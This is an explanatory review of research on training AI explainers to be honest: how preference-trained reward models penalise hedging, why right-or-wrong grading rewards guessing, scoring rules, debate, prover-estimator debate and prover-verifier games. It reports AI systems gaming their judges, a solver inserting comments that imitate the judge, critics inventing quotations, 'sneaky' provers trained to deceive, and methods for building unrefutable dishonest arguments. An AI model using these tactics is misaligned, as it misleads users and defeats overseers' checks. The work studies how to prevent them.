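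### Explanations people like and explanations that help

People can also approve of unhelpful explanations when nobody is flattering or deceiving them, because they may not know which explanations help. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings by Buçinca and colleagues. The first, from 2020, was that people's trust in different kinds of explanation, and their preferences among them, did not predict how well they did on the same decisions. The second, from 2021, was that people gave their least favourable ratings to the design that helped them most.

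An explanation can even make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible answers to 100 common-sense questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

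A supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point, but it lowered the rating of right answers by 0.26 points for questions about social situations and 0.44 for general knowledge. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general knowledge questions. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Showing the arguments on both sides together didn't restore the original gap for either set.

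These ratings measure plausibility, not whether people like an explanation or find it useful. But if a developer rewarded a model for raising them, arguing for a wrong answer would increase its reward more than arguing for a right one. Using AI judges wouldn't avoid this problem. When OpenAI's models rated the same answers to the social questions, a supporting argument raised the ratings of right answers by 0.26 points and those of wrong answers by 0.88.

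Shu and colleagues tested training on preferences more directly. Their participants read short Reddit-style posts and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. The explanations listed features to look for but gave no verdict. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between two explanations, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train the explainer. They compared this explainer with several others in an experiment with 1,277 people.

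Without any explanation, people were right about 50% of the time. They were right between 51% and 55% of the time with explanations from any of three models: the preference-trained model, an untrained model, and a model rewarded for classifying posts correctly itself. Explanations from a model trained to improve people's predicted decisions raised the figure to 64%, so useful explanations were possible, but training on raters' preferences hadn't produced them.

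Much of the difference came from posts that an AI had written. For these, fewer than 40% of the preference-trained model's explanations pointed mainly to signs of AI authorship, according to an AI judge. More often they pointed to features that people associate with human writers, such as informal, emotional language. An explanation could lead the reader toward the wrong answer even if every feature it mentioned was present in the post.

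## Do reward signals punish honest uncertainty?

The crop assistant will stop reporting an honest 69% if its training scores that report well below a recommendation that states no uncertainty. Two common reward signals favor the unhedged answer in this way. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower than plain ones, even when the plain answer is wrong, and tests that mark answers only as right or wrong give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

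### How reward models score a hedge

In an early test of reward models, *Relying on the Unreliable* had an open model from the OpenAssistant project score replies, phrased in 30 common ways, to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means the model predicts that people would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

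The preference data behind this reward model were much less one-sided. Raters had a mild bias against hedging and none in favour of sounding certain. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and in direct comparisons they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

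The two measurements are hard to compare directly because texts in the preference data differed in many ways besides their hedges. Still, the reward model may have turned a slight preference into a heavy penalty on hedges. The language models' behavior is consistent with such a penalty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions trained only to continue text used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while those trained with RLHF did the opposite.

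### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top model in a standard ranking of reward models. They used questions with known answers, from school mathematics to graduate-level subjects, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. A good reward model that knows the subject should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer.

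The reward models usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, except for one model on one of the four sets of questions. Hedging a right answer also made the models more likely to score it below an unhedged wrong one, which reduced their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.

The table shows both effects, averaged over the four sets of questions, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised. A negative loss means accuracy rose slightly when the right answer had a hedge.

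| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork, smallest version | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| Skywork, based on Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |
| AllenAI, based on Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |

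The older OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it was right only about half the time to begin with, no better than chance. The newer models were far more accurate to begin with and penalised hedges more heavily.

If a hedge lowers the score of right and wrong answers alike, an assistant scores best by stating its answer plainly, even if it is only 1% sure. Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues recommend, a hedge would lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The crop assistant, which is 69% sure, would then gain by hedging if the increase were at least 2.2 times the decrease (0.69/0.31).

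### Removing the penalty

The correction changes the long list of numbers that a reward model uses to represent a whole answer just before scoring it. Fein and colleagues recorded these lists for many answers with and without a hedge, then subtracted one group's average list from the other's. The difference is a direction that represents hedging. For every new answer, they removed the part of the list that lay along this direction and used the reward model to calculate a score from the rest. For example, if an answer's list were (3, 4) and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4).

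This nearly eliminated the penalty without any retraining, and the reward models' average accuracy on a broad test of answer quality stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also treated hedges more sensibly. When a model had ranked the answers to a question correctly, it usually still scored the plain right answer above the hedged one. When it had ranked them wrongly, it usually scored the hedged version higher; this held in 18 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set.

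A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how well the label a reward model scored highest correlated with whether the model had picked the right answer. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model. For the two Llama-based models, which had started with the highest correlations, the full correction removed useful information along with the bias. The correlation for the Llama-based Skywork model fell from 0.35 to 0.13, though a half-strength correction avoided the loss.

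Nobody has yet shown that the correction makes a language model more honest, because Fein and colleagues didn't train one with the corrected scores. They also measured the bias mainly on questions with definite answers, and with one rather strong hedge. A reward model that merely stops penalising hedges does little to teach an assistant which claims to hedge. To teach that, the score has to depend on whether the hedged claim was true, and a reward model can reflect this only as far as it can identify the correct answer.

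### Confidence in numbers

The experiments on human listeners suggested that an honest explainer should give a number instead of saying "I'm not sure". Reward models may penalise a low number too. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to copies of the same answer, 0 to 3 out of 10 for low confidence and 7 to 10 for high. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of a pair.

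Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the RLHF versions stayed near the top of the scale. They conclude that RLHF makes models more overconfident, but their other results are mixed. Ordinary RLHF reduced Llama 3's calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) in nine of twelve tests, and accuracy rose in all nine. A model that always claims to be nearly certain will seem better calibrated as it gets more answers right, even if it is barely more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In most of these tests, Llama 3's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

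In one of their remedies, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence in answers that raters had chosen and low confidence in those they had rejected. On the common-sense questions, this reduced Llama 3's calibration error from 17 points to 12 when it answered without reasoning first. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but it ties confidence to raters' approval instead of truth. If raters choose a convincing error, the reward model learns to favour high confidence in it.

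### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers can avoid raters' biases by rewarding answers that a program can check, but this creates a different reason to hide doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose an assistant is only 5% sure of its best guess. Its expected scores are:

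- Guess: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05
- Say "I don't know": 0

Guessing has the higher expected score, however small the chance of being right, unless wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, an assistant that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 4 points puts the threshold at 80%, the same as the farmer's. The crop assistant would then expect to lose 0.55 points by recommending the new treatment at 69%, and to gain 0.20 by recommending it at 84%.

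Most popular tests of language models have no such penalty, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work. Its example is SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer choosing between them on accuracy would therefore pick o4-mini, even though it guesses more often.

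The same problem can discourage developers from fixing a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. When the researchers told the models the scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions, and graded by those rules, the same method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

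Telling the models about the penalty was not enough to make them cautious. They abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit, but when the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models without the double-checking would have scored higher by abstaining every time. A model that misjudges its chance of being right can guess too often even when the scoring discourages it.

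Changing the reward during training has a larger effect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the usual reward for short factual questions, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. The paper trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that also gave a full point for admitting uncertainty. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model went from rarely abstaining to abstaining 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%, while right answers fell from about 22% to 18%.

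If "I don't know" earns full credit, however, a model that only maximized this reward would abstain whenever it had any doubt, because a guess earns a full point only if it is right. The trained model didn't go that far, but a smaller credit is safer in principle. If abstaining earns 0.8 points, answering gives a higher expected score only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit can greatly reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

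A reward for abstaining still doesn't solve the crop assistant's problem. The farmer is better off hearing "69%" than "I don't know", because six favourable trials out of ten are evidence. The grader has to score the probability itself to reward that report.

### Paying for accuracy and approval together

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score. If the assistant reports a probability *r* that the new treatment is better, its penalty is (1 − *r*)² if that turns out to be true and *r*² if not. An assistant that believes the probability is *p* therefore expects a penalty of

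*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the assistant minimises its penalty by setting *r* equal to *p*. Any other report adds (*r* − *p*)² to the average penalty. If *p* is 69%, claiming 80% adds 0.11², or 0.0121.

Lovén and Tarkoma analyse what happens when the same report also determines whether an overseer approves the assistant's recommendation. Suppose approval is worth 0.0225 to the assistant, in the same units as the penalty, and the overseer wants to approve only when the assistant is at least 80% sure. If the overseer simply approves any report of 80% or more, an assistant that is 69% sure will claim 80%, because the exaggeration adds only 0.0121 to its expected penalty. Any assistant that is between 65% and 80% sure would do the same, because exaggerating by less than 15 percentage points adds less than 0.15²,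 or 0.0225.

The overseer can use this calculation to set a better bar. An assistant that is 80% sure would pay up to 0.0225 for approval, which is enough to exaggerate by 15 points. If the overseer sets the bar at 95%, assistants that are more than 80% sure find it worthwhile to reach the bar, and those that are less sure do not. The general formula for the Brier score is

bar = desired threshold + √(value of approval).

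This is how assistants with different results from the ten crop trials would respond to each bar:

| Favourable trials | Honest confidence | Bar at 80% | Bar at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 50% | Reports 50%, rejected | Reports 50%, rejected |
| Six | 69% | Claims 80%, approved | Reports 69%, rejected |
| Seven | 84% | Reports 84%, approved | Claims 95%, approved |
| Eight | 92% | Reports 92%, approved | Claims 95%, approved |
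| Nine | 96% | Reports 96%, approved | Reports 96%, approved |

With the higher bar, the overseer makes every decision correctly, although two of the reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that some inflation is unavoidable here. With these instruments alone, an approval rule can keep every report honest only by ignoring the reports, and a rule that ignores them can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. The overseer could restore honest reports by charging the assistant exactly 0.0225 for each approval, but the model doesn't allow such a charge.

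The inflation doesn't harm an overseer who only approves or rejects, but a farmer who uses the reported probability to decide how much land to treat would treat too much after hearing 95% from an assistant that was only 84% sure. The farmer couldn't correct for this exactly, because assistants with seven favourable trials make the same claim as those with eight.

### When no bar works

A suitable bar exists only if the reward for approval is small enough. An assistant that is 80% sure loses only 0.2², or 0.04, even by claiming 100%. If approval adds 0.10, an assistant that is 69% sure will claim 100% to get it, because doing so loses only 0.31², or about 0.096, so no bar can exclude that assistant.

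The overseer could then approve only some of the assistants that claim 100%, chosen at random. Approving 40% of them reduces the expected prize to 0.04, so only assistants that are more than 80% sure gain from the claim. But the overseer then rejects 60% of the recommendations it should have approved. Another option is the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who claims 100% and is wrong. With this score, some bar below 100% works no matter how much approval is worth.

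The overseer also has to know how much approval is worth to the assistant. Suppose it sets the bar at 95% because it expects approval to be worth 0.0225. If the true value is 0.07, an assistant that is 69% confident will claim 95% and get approval. If the true value is 0.01, an assistant that is 84% confident would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly and the overseer wrongly rejects it. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that the value of approval depends on how developers trained the assistant, which the overseer may not know. Developers can reduce the problem by giving accuracy more weight in training. Doubling that weight would halve the value of approval relative to accuracy and lower the right bar from 95% to about 91%.

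The model also assumes that the overseer announces its rule first, the assistant responds in whatever way earns it the most reward, they interact only once, and the recommendation either succeeds or fails. The most important simplifying assumption is that someone later observes the outcome and applies the penalty. The farmer's harvest might serve as that outcome, although one harvest can be a poor guide to which treatment is better on average.

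Raters seldom learn whether an explanation was right, so nobody applies the penalty for being wrong. The reward for sounding sure is also usually unknown, because it is hidden inside a reward model and varies with the wording, as the scores for plain, emphatic and hedged answers show. An explanation also may not state a probability that could be scored.

In this model, exaggeration carries no penalty when no one observes the outcome. If approval has any positive value, every assistant will then claim whatever confidence approval requires, and raising that requirement only makes the claims more extreme.

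## Which rewards make honest explanations pay?

Raters who never learn the outcome can't penalise an explainer for being wrong, so developers have to reward honesty in some other way. A model told to make only accurate claims can still mislead with true statements, and raising the approval threshold works only if someone checks the outcome later. More promising options are to reward a rival for exposing what an explainer hides, train the judge on examples of deception, or reward explanations on questions whose answers developers already know.

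Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a yardstick for comparing such rewards, called the agent score difference. It expresses the truth advantage as a single number, based on what a judge believes after an AI agent argues each side in a separate conversation:

log(belief in the true answer after the case for it) − log(belief in the false answer after the case for it).

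If these beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The agent gets a higher reward by arguing for the truth when the difference is positive, and by arguing for the falsehood when it is negative.

This measure is a version of the truth comparison, so it can miss dishonest arguments for true conclusions. If the new treatment is better and a case for the old one would leave the farmer 60% sure of the wrong answer, the difference is 0.14 for an honest report (69%) and 0.34 for one with an invented seventh trial (84%). A reward can therefore do well on this measure while giving credit for invented evidence.

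Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. Their version of the measure is based on the Brier score and, by their formula, equals twice the gap between the two beliefs.

| What the judge hears | Score difference | Gap between the two beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two agents | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
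| Nothing | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One agent's argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
| A dialogue with one agent | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

When the judge hears nothing, the agent's reward is the judge's existing belief in its answer. Letting the judge hear one persuasive argument, the closest of these setups to ordinary RLHF, gave the agent no more reason to argue for the truth. Letting the judge question the agent gave it much less reason to do so. The questioning may not be the cause, though, because only the agents in the dialogues were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Debate did only slightly better than having the judge hear nothing, and the test used only one judge model.

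### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one assistant shows the farmer only the six trials that favoured the new treatment, which would leave the farmer 92% sure if no one replied. A rival with the same records can point to the four missing trials, which brings the farmer back to 69%. If the first assistant invents a seventh favourable trial, the rival can ask which field it was in. An assistant that expects these replies gains nothing by leaving out trials or making them up, and may lose the farmer's trust if it does.

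Debate can also help a judge who could never check the whole explanation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to defend it.
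3. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the working system uses a different version of the library.

A person can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Debate works only if the rival can find the flaw in an explanation and the judge can settle the last disagreement. It also rewards one side for arguing for the wrong answer, so it relies on the truth being easier to defend. Debate does little to reward an explainer that admits doubt, because a judge who only picks a winner may still prefer whoever sounds more certain.

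### Debate with human judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two 2024 results that seem to conflict. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, which gave the judge information as well as criticism.

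Two later experiments tested debate on people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, then talked either to two opposed GPT-4o debaters or to one GPT-4o consultant that argued for a randomly chosen side. They then judged the claims again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

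Their published counts also allow a rough version of the score difference. The consultant's side won 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a gap of 21 points. Before hearing the consultant, people had chosen the right answer 61% of the time and the wrong one 39%, a gap of 23 points. So, as in the mathematics test, the consultant had no more reason to favour the truth than people's existing beliefs gave it. In the debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a gap of 40 points, up from 26 beforehand.

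Debate also made people's confidence ratings more accurate, but still not reliable. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but again did not improve with a lone consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

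The 16-point rise probably overstates what debate did. The debate group started well below 50% on a two-choice question, so its members could have improved by guessing again at random. In two other groups, reading the same kind of debate before discussing it raised accuracy from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups, about 320 people went from roughly 48% right to 59%. That is good evidence that debate helps, but people still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten.

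Results with AI judges are more mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible reason for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic, which was free to agree, assessed it for the weaker model, which acted as judge. The critic helped in three pairs, mainly by reducing the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. This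 explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Developers might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate by generating little more than one extra answer.

### Training with a critic

These experiments did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early attempt to do so, and compared debaters with a lone consultant on questions about stories. The consultant became more repetitive as training went on, and most of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' strategies also carried over better than the consultant's to a judge not used in the training.

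*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a critic can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. One model solved hard mathematics problems and also acted as the critic. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

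Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. This behaviour didn't develop when the critic was included, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
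| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so lasting accuracy matters more.

The critic did not become honest. It received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and it learned to attack nearly everything, even when instructed to confirm correct work. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words or fewer, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply restored much of the judge's lost accuracy.

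They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever that was. The critic learned slowly, although in a separate test it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Recognizing a correct solution and convincing a judge of it seem to be different skills, and convincing the judge was harder to train in this experiment.

A critic can reduce an explainer's reward for inventing claims or presenting evidence selectively, provided the critic isn't rewarded for inventing flaws. The evidence for this comes from mathematics, where a flaw is usually a definite mistake. The approach may be harder to apply to a summary of crop trials, where the dispute might be about emphasis.

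### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate assumes that someone can find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that this assumption often fails. In the debates they ran between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could build an argument with an error that neither side could locate.

Suppose an assistant uses a hundred-step argument about soil, weather and plant growth to show that the old treatment is better, and one of the steps is false. Its rival knows from the trials that the conclusion is probably wrong, but not which step is false. It can only say that each step has about a 1% chance of being false. If the farmer checks one step at random, there is a 99% chance of missing the error. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the farmer would have to check 90 steps.

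The farmer can't reject all long arguments, because an honest one may also need a hundred steps. A dishonest rival could then say that one of the steps must be wrong, without saying which. The farmer hears the same exchange whether the long argument is honest or dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build such an argument on purpose without having to know which of its claims are false. The debater picks a claim that would support its answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues for that claim in the same way, and continues until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

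Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from mathematics that uses a very large number, the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly confirm that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which.

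Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough to search for errors or strong enough to hold despite a few errors. They doubt that many important decisions rest on arguments that meet either condition.

### Paying for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply to this problem. It lets the critic express doubt without having to find the error:

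1. The prover gives an answer and breaks its case into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim down further.
4. After several rounds, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

The prover gets a reward for correctly saying whether a probability is too high or too low, and the reward is bigger when the error is larger. The protocol measures the error by comparing each probability with the estimator's answers about the smaller claims beneath it and, at the last step, with the person's judgment.

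In the hundred-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, because it expects one step to be false. The prover can't identify the false step either. If it picks a step at random and claims 99% is too low, it will usually be right, but only by one percentage point, so a tangled argument earns it almost no reward.

Unfortunately, an honest prover with a hundred true steps is in much the same position. A dishonest estimator can give each step 99% and reject the conclusion, though each step's probability is again only one point off. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its claims can't greatly change its conclusion.

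Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, ρ, to measure how much errors in individual claims can affect a conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A conclusion that depends on every one of a hundred steps has a ρ of 100. They contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it works, when two thirds did. There, ρ is only 4, because errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority.

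The prover must also know whether each of its smaller claims is true. Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that an honest prover can win, and that an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. They have corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main proof defined stability.

The guarantee may be hard to use in training even when its assumptions hold. It ensures that the honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* sets the number of rounds. When *d* is 3, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100. The last round alone can change the prover's reward by up to 1, so a training algorithm might not detect such a small advantage. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether real models would learn to argue honestly this way.

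### Training the judge on lies

A judge can also learn to resist deception by seeing many examples of it. Prover-verifier training therefore keeps updating the judge, whereas ordinary approval training often keeps the reward model fixed.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this on school mathematics. They trained a large model, the prover, to play two roles. It was rewarded for convincing solutions that were correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. They trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover against the improved verifier, and repeated the cycle.

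In the helpful role, any correct solution gets a higher reward than any wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. The verifier's score only affects the ranking of solutions that are equally correct. The prover therefore can't make up for a wrong answer by explaining it well, which it could do under ordinary approval training.

The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, human checkers with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately, so the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. Developers would need to keep the sneaky role out of any product.

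Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. It was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions were hard for people to check. The researchers call the accuracy lost in exchange for clearer explanations the "legibility tax".

This method mainly counters invention, because the verifier trains on new examples of convincing errors in each round. It could also train a verifier to detect selective evidence, but only if the verifier can identify what is missing. The method needs questions with known answers. The experiment used problems with a single correct number, so a solution that said "probably 42" would gain nothing for admitting doubt.

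### Paying for the right amount of confidence

Debate can penalise honest doubt if the judge only picks a winner. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. Such claims turn out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater looks better. Training on wins would therefore favour exaggeration.

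The proposed remedy is a proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, the debater who puts the claim's probability at 99.99% scores about 0.02 more than its honest rival when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 higher.

Developers can use the same idea without a debate, by having a model give an answer and its confidence, *q*, that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues studied such calibration rewards in 2025. A simple version gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

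*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model gets the highest average reward by giving its most likely answer and setting *q* equal to *p*. For the crop assistant, recommending the new treatment with 69% confidence earns 0.48 on average, while claiming 90% confidence earns 0.43. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns almost nothing, but the model no longer benefits from presenting it as knowledge.

Better evidence also raises the assistant's average reward. If the assistant can sort the cases where it was 69% sure into some where it is 95% sure and others where it is 50% sure, its average reward rises from 0.48 to about 0.53, because *p*² rises faster at higher confidence.

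Calibration rewards remove the training penalty for hedging, but they don't depend on the reasons the model gives. An assistant could report 69% confidence and support it with invented trials. The method also requires someone to know whether each answer was right. Adding a large enough reward for approval would make the model exaggerate again.

### Paying for what the listener gets right

The score could instead apply to the farmer's belief after hearing the explanation. Suppose the assistant pays a Brier penalty based on how sure the farmer is that the new treatment is better. Since the full evidence supports 69%, any other belief increases the average penalty:

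| What the assistant says | Farmer's belief | Farmer approves? | Extra average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but it may be better" | 60% | No | 0.01 |
| All ten trials and the 69% figure | 69% | No | None |
| Only the six favourable trials | 92% | Yes | 0.05 |
| "Ten out of ten trials" | 98% | Yes | 0.08 |

This score penalises the last two explanations, which approval rewards. It also encourages the assistant to find wording that doesn't make the farmer more doubtful than the evidence justifies. Of the rewards considered here, only this score directly counters all three problems: selective evidence, invention and the penalty for hedging.

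This scheme still rewards accurate beliefs rather than honest reasons. If an honest report would leave a sceptical farmer only 60% confident, the assistant could get a higher reward by exaggerating until the farmer was 69% confident.

Shu and colleagues built a simpler reward of this kind for their experiment on spotting AI-written text. It scored people's decisions, because participants gave a verdict, not a probability. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read a text and an explanation. They then trained a simulator to predict people's decisions, and rewarded the explainer according to its predicted chance of a correct decision.

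Explanations trained with this reward raised people's accuracy to 63.8%, 8 to 13 points above the alternatives. Training on preferences also achieved its aim, since people preferred the resulting explanations to those of untrained models 62% of the time.

The method also worked on a second task, guessing whether a speaker in the US Congress was a Democrat or a Republican. People guessed correctly 61.7% of the time with explanations from the trained model, compared with 51.2% with explanations from a model that was given only instructions and examples.

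The simulator had to learn from real people. When Shu and colleagues replaced the volunteers' decisions with an AI model's guesses about the same texts, the trained explanations raised accuracy to only 55.2%. With the original explanations, the AI model was right 76% of the time and the volunteers 51%, so an explanation that is enough for a well-informed model may not help a person who knows less.

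Even the simulator trained on people overestimated how often they would be right when given the explanations it had helped to produce. It predicted 71.2%, but the result was 63.7% before statistical adjustment. Its predictions for the other trained explainers were close to the results or too low. The explainer had probably learned to exploit some of the simulator's mistakes, as a model trained on approval exploits mistakes in a reward model. More training could widen the gap unless developers kept collecting new human decisions.

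The reward was also calculated using labels of who had written each text, which the explainer didn't see. For AI-written texts, 81% of the trained explanations pointed mainly to signs of AI authorship, compared with fewer than 40% for the other methods. This helped people decide correctly, but the reward didn't require the explainer to mention signs that pointed the other way. An explainer trained like this may learn to select evidence for whatever it thinks is true, and its listeners would have little protection when it is wrong.
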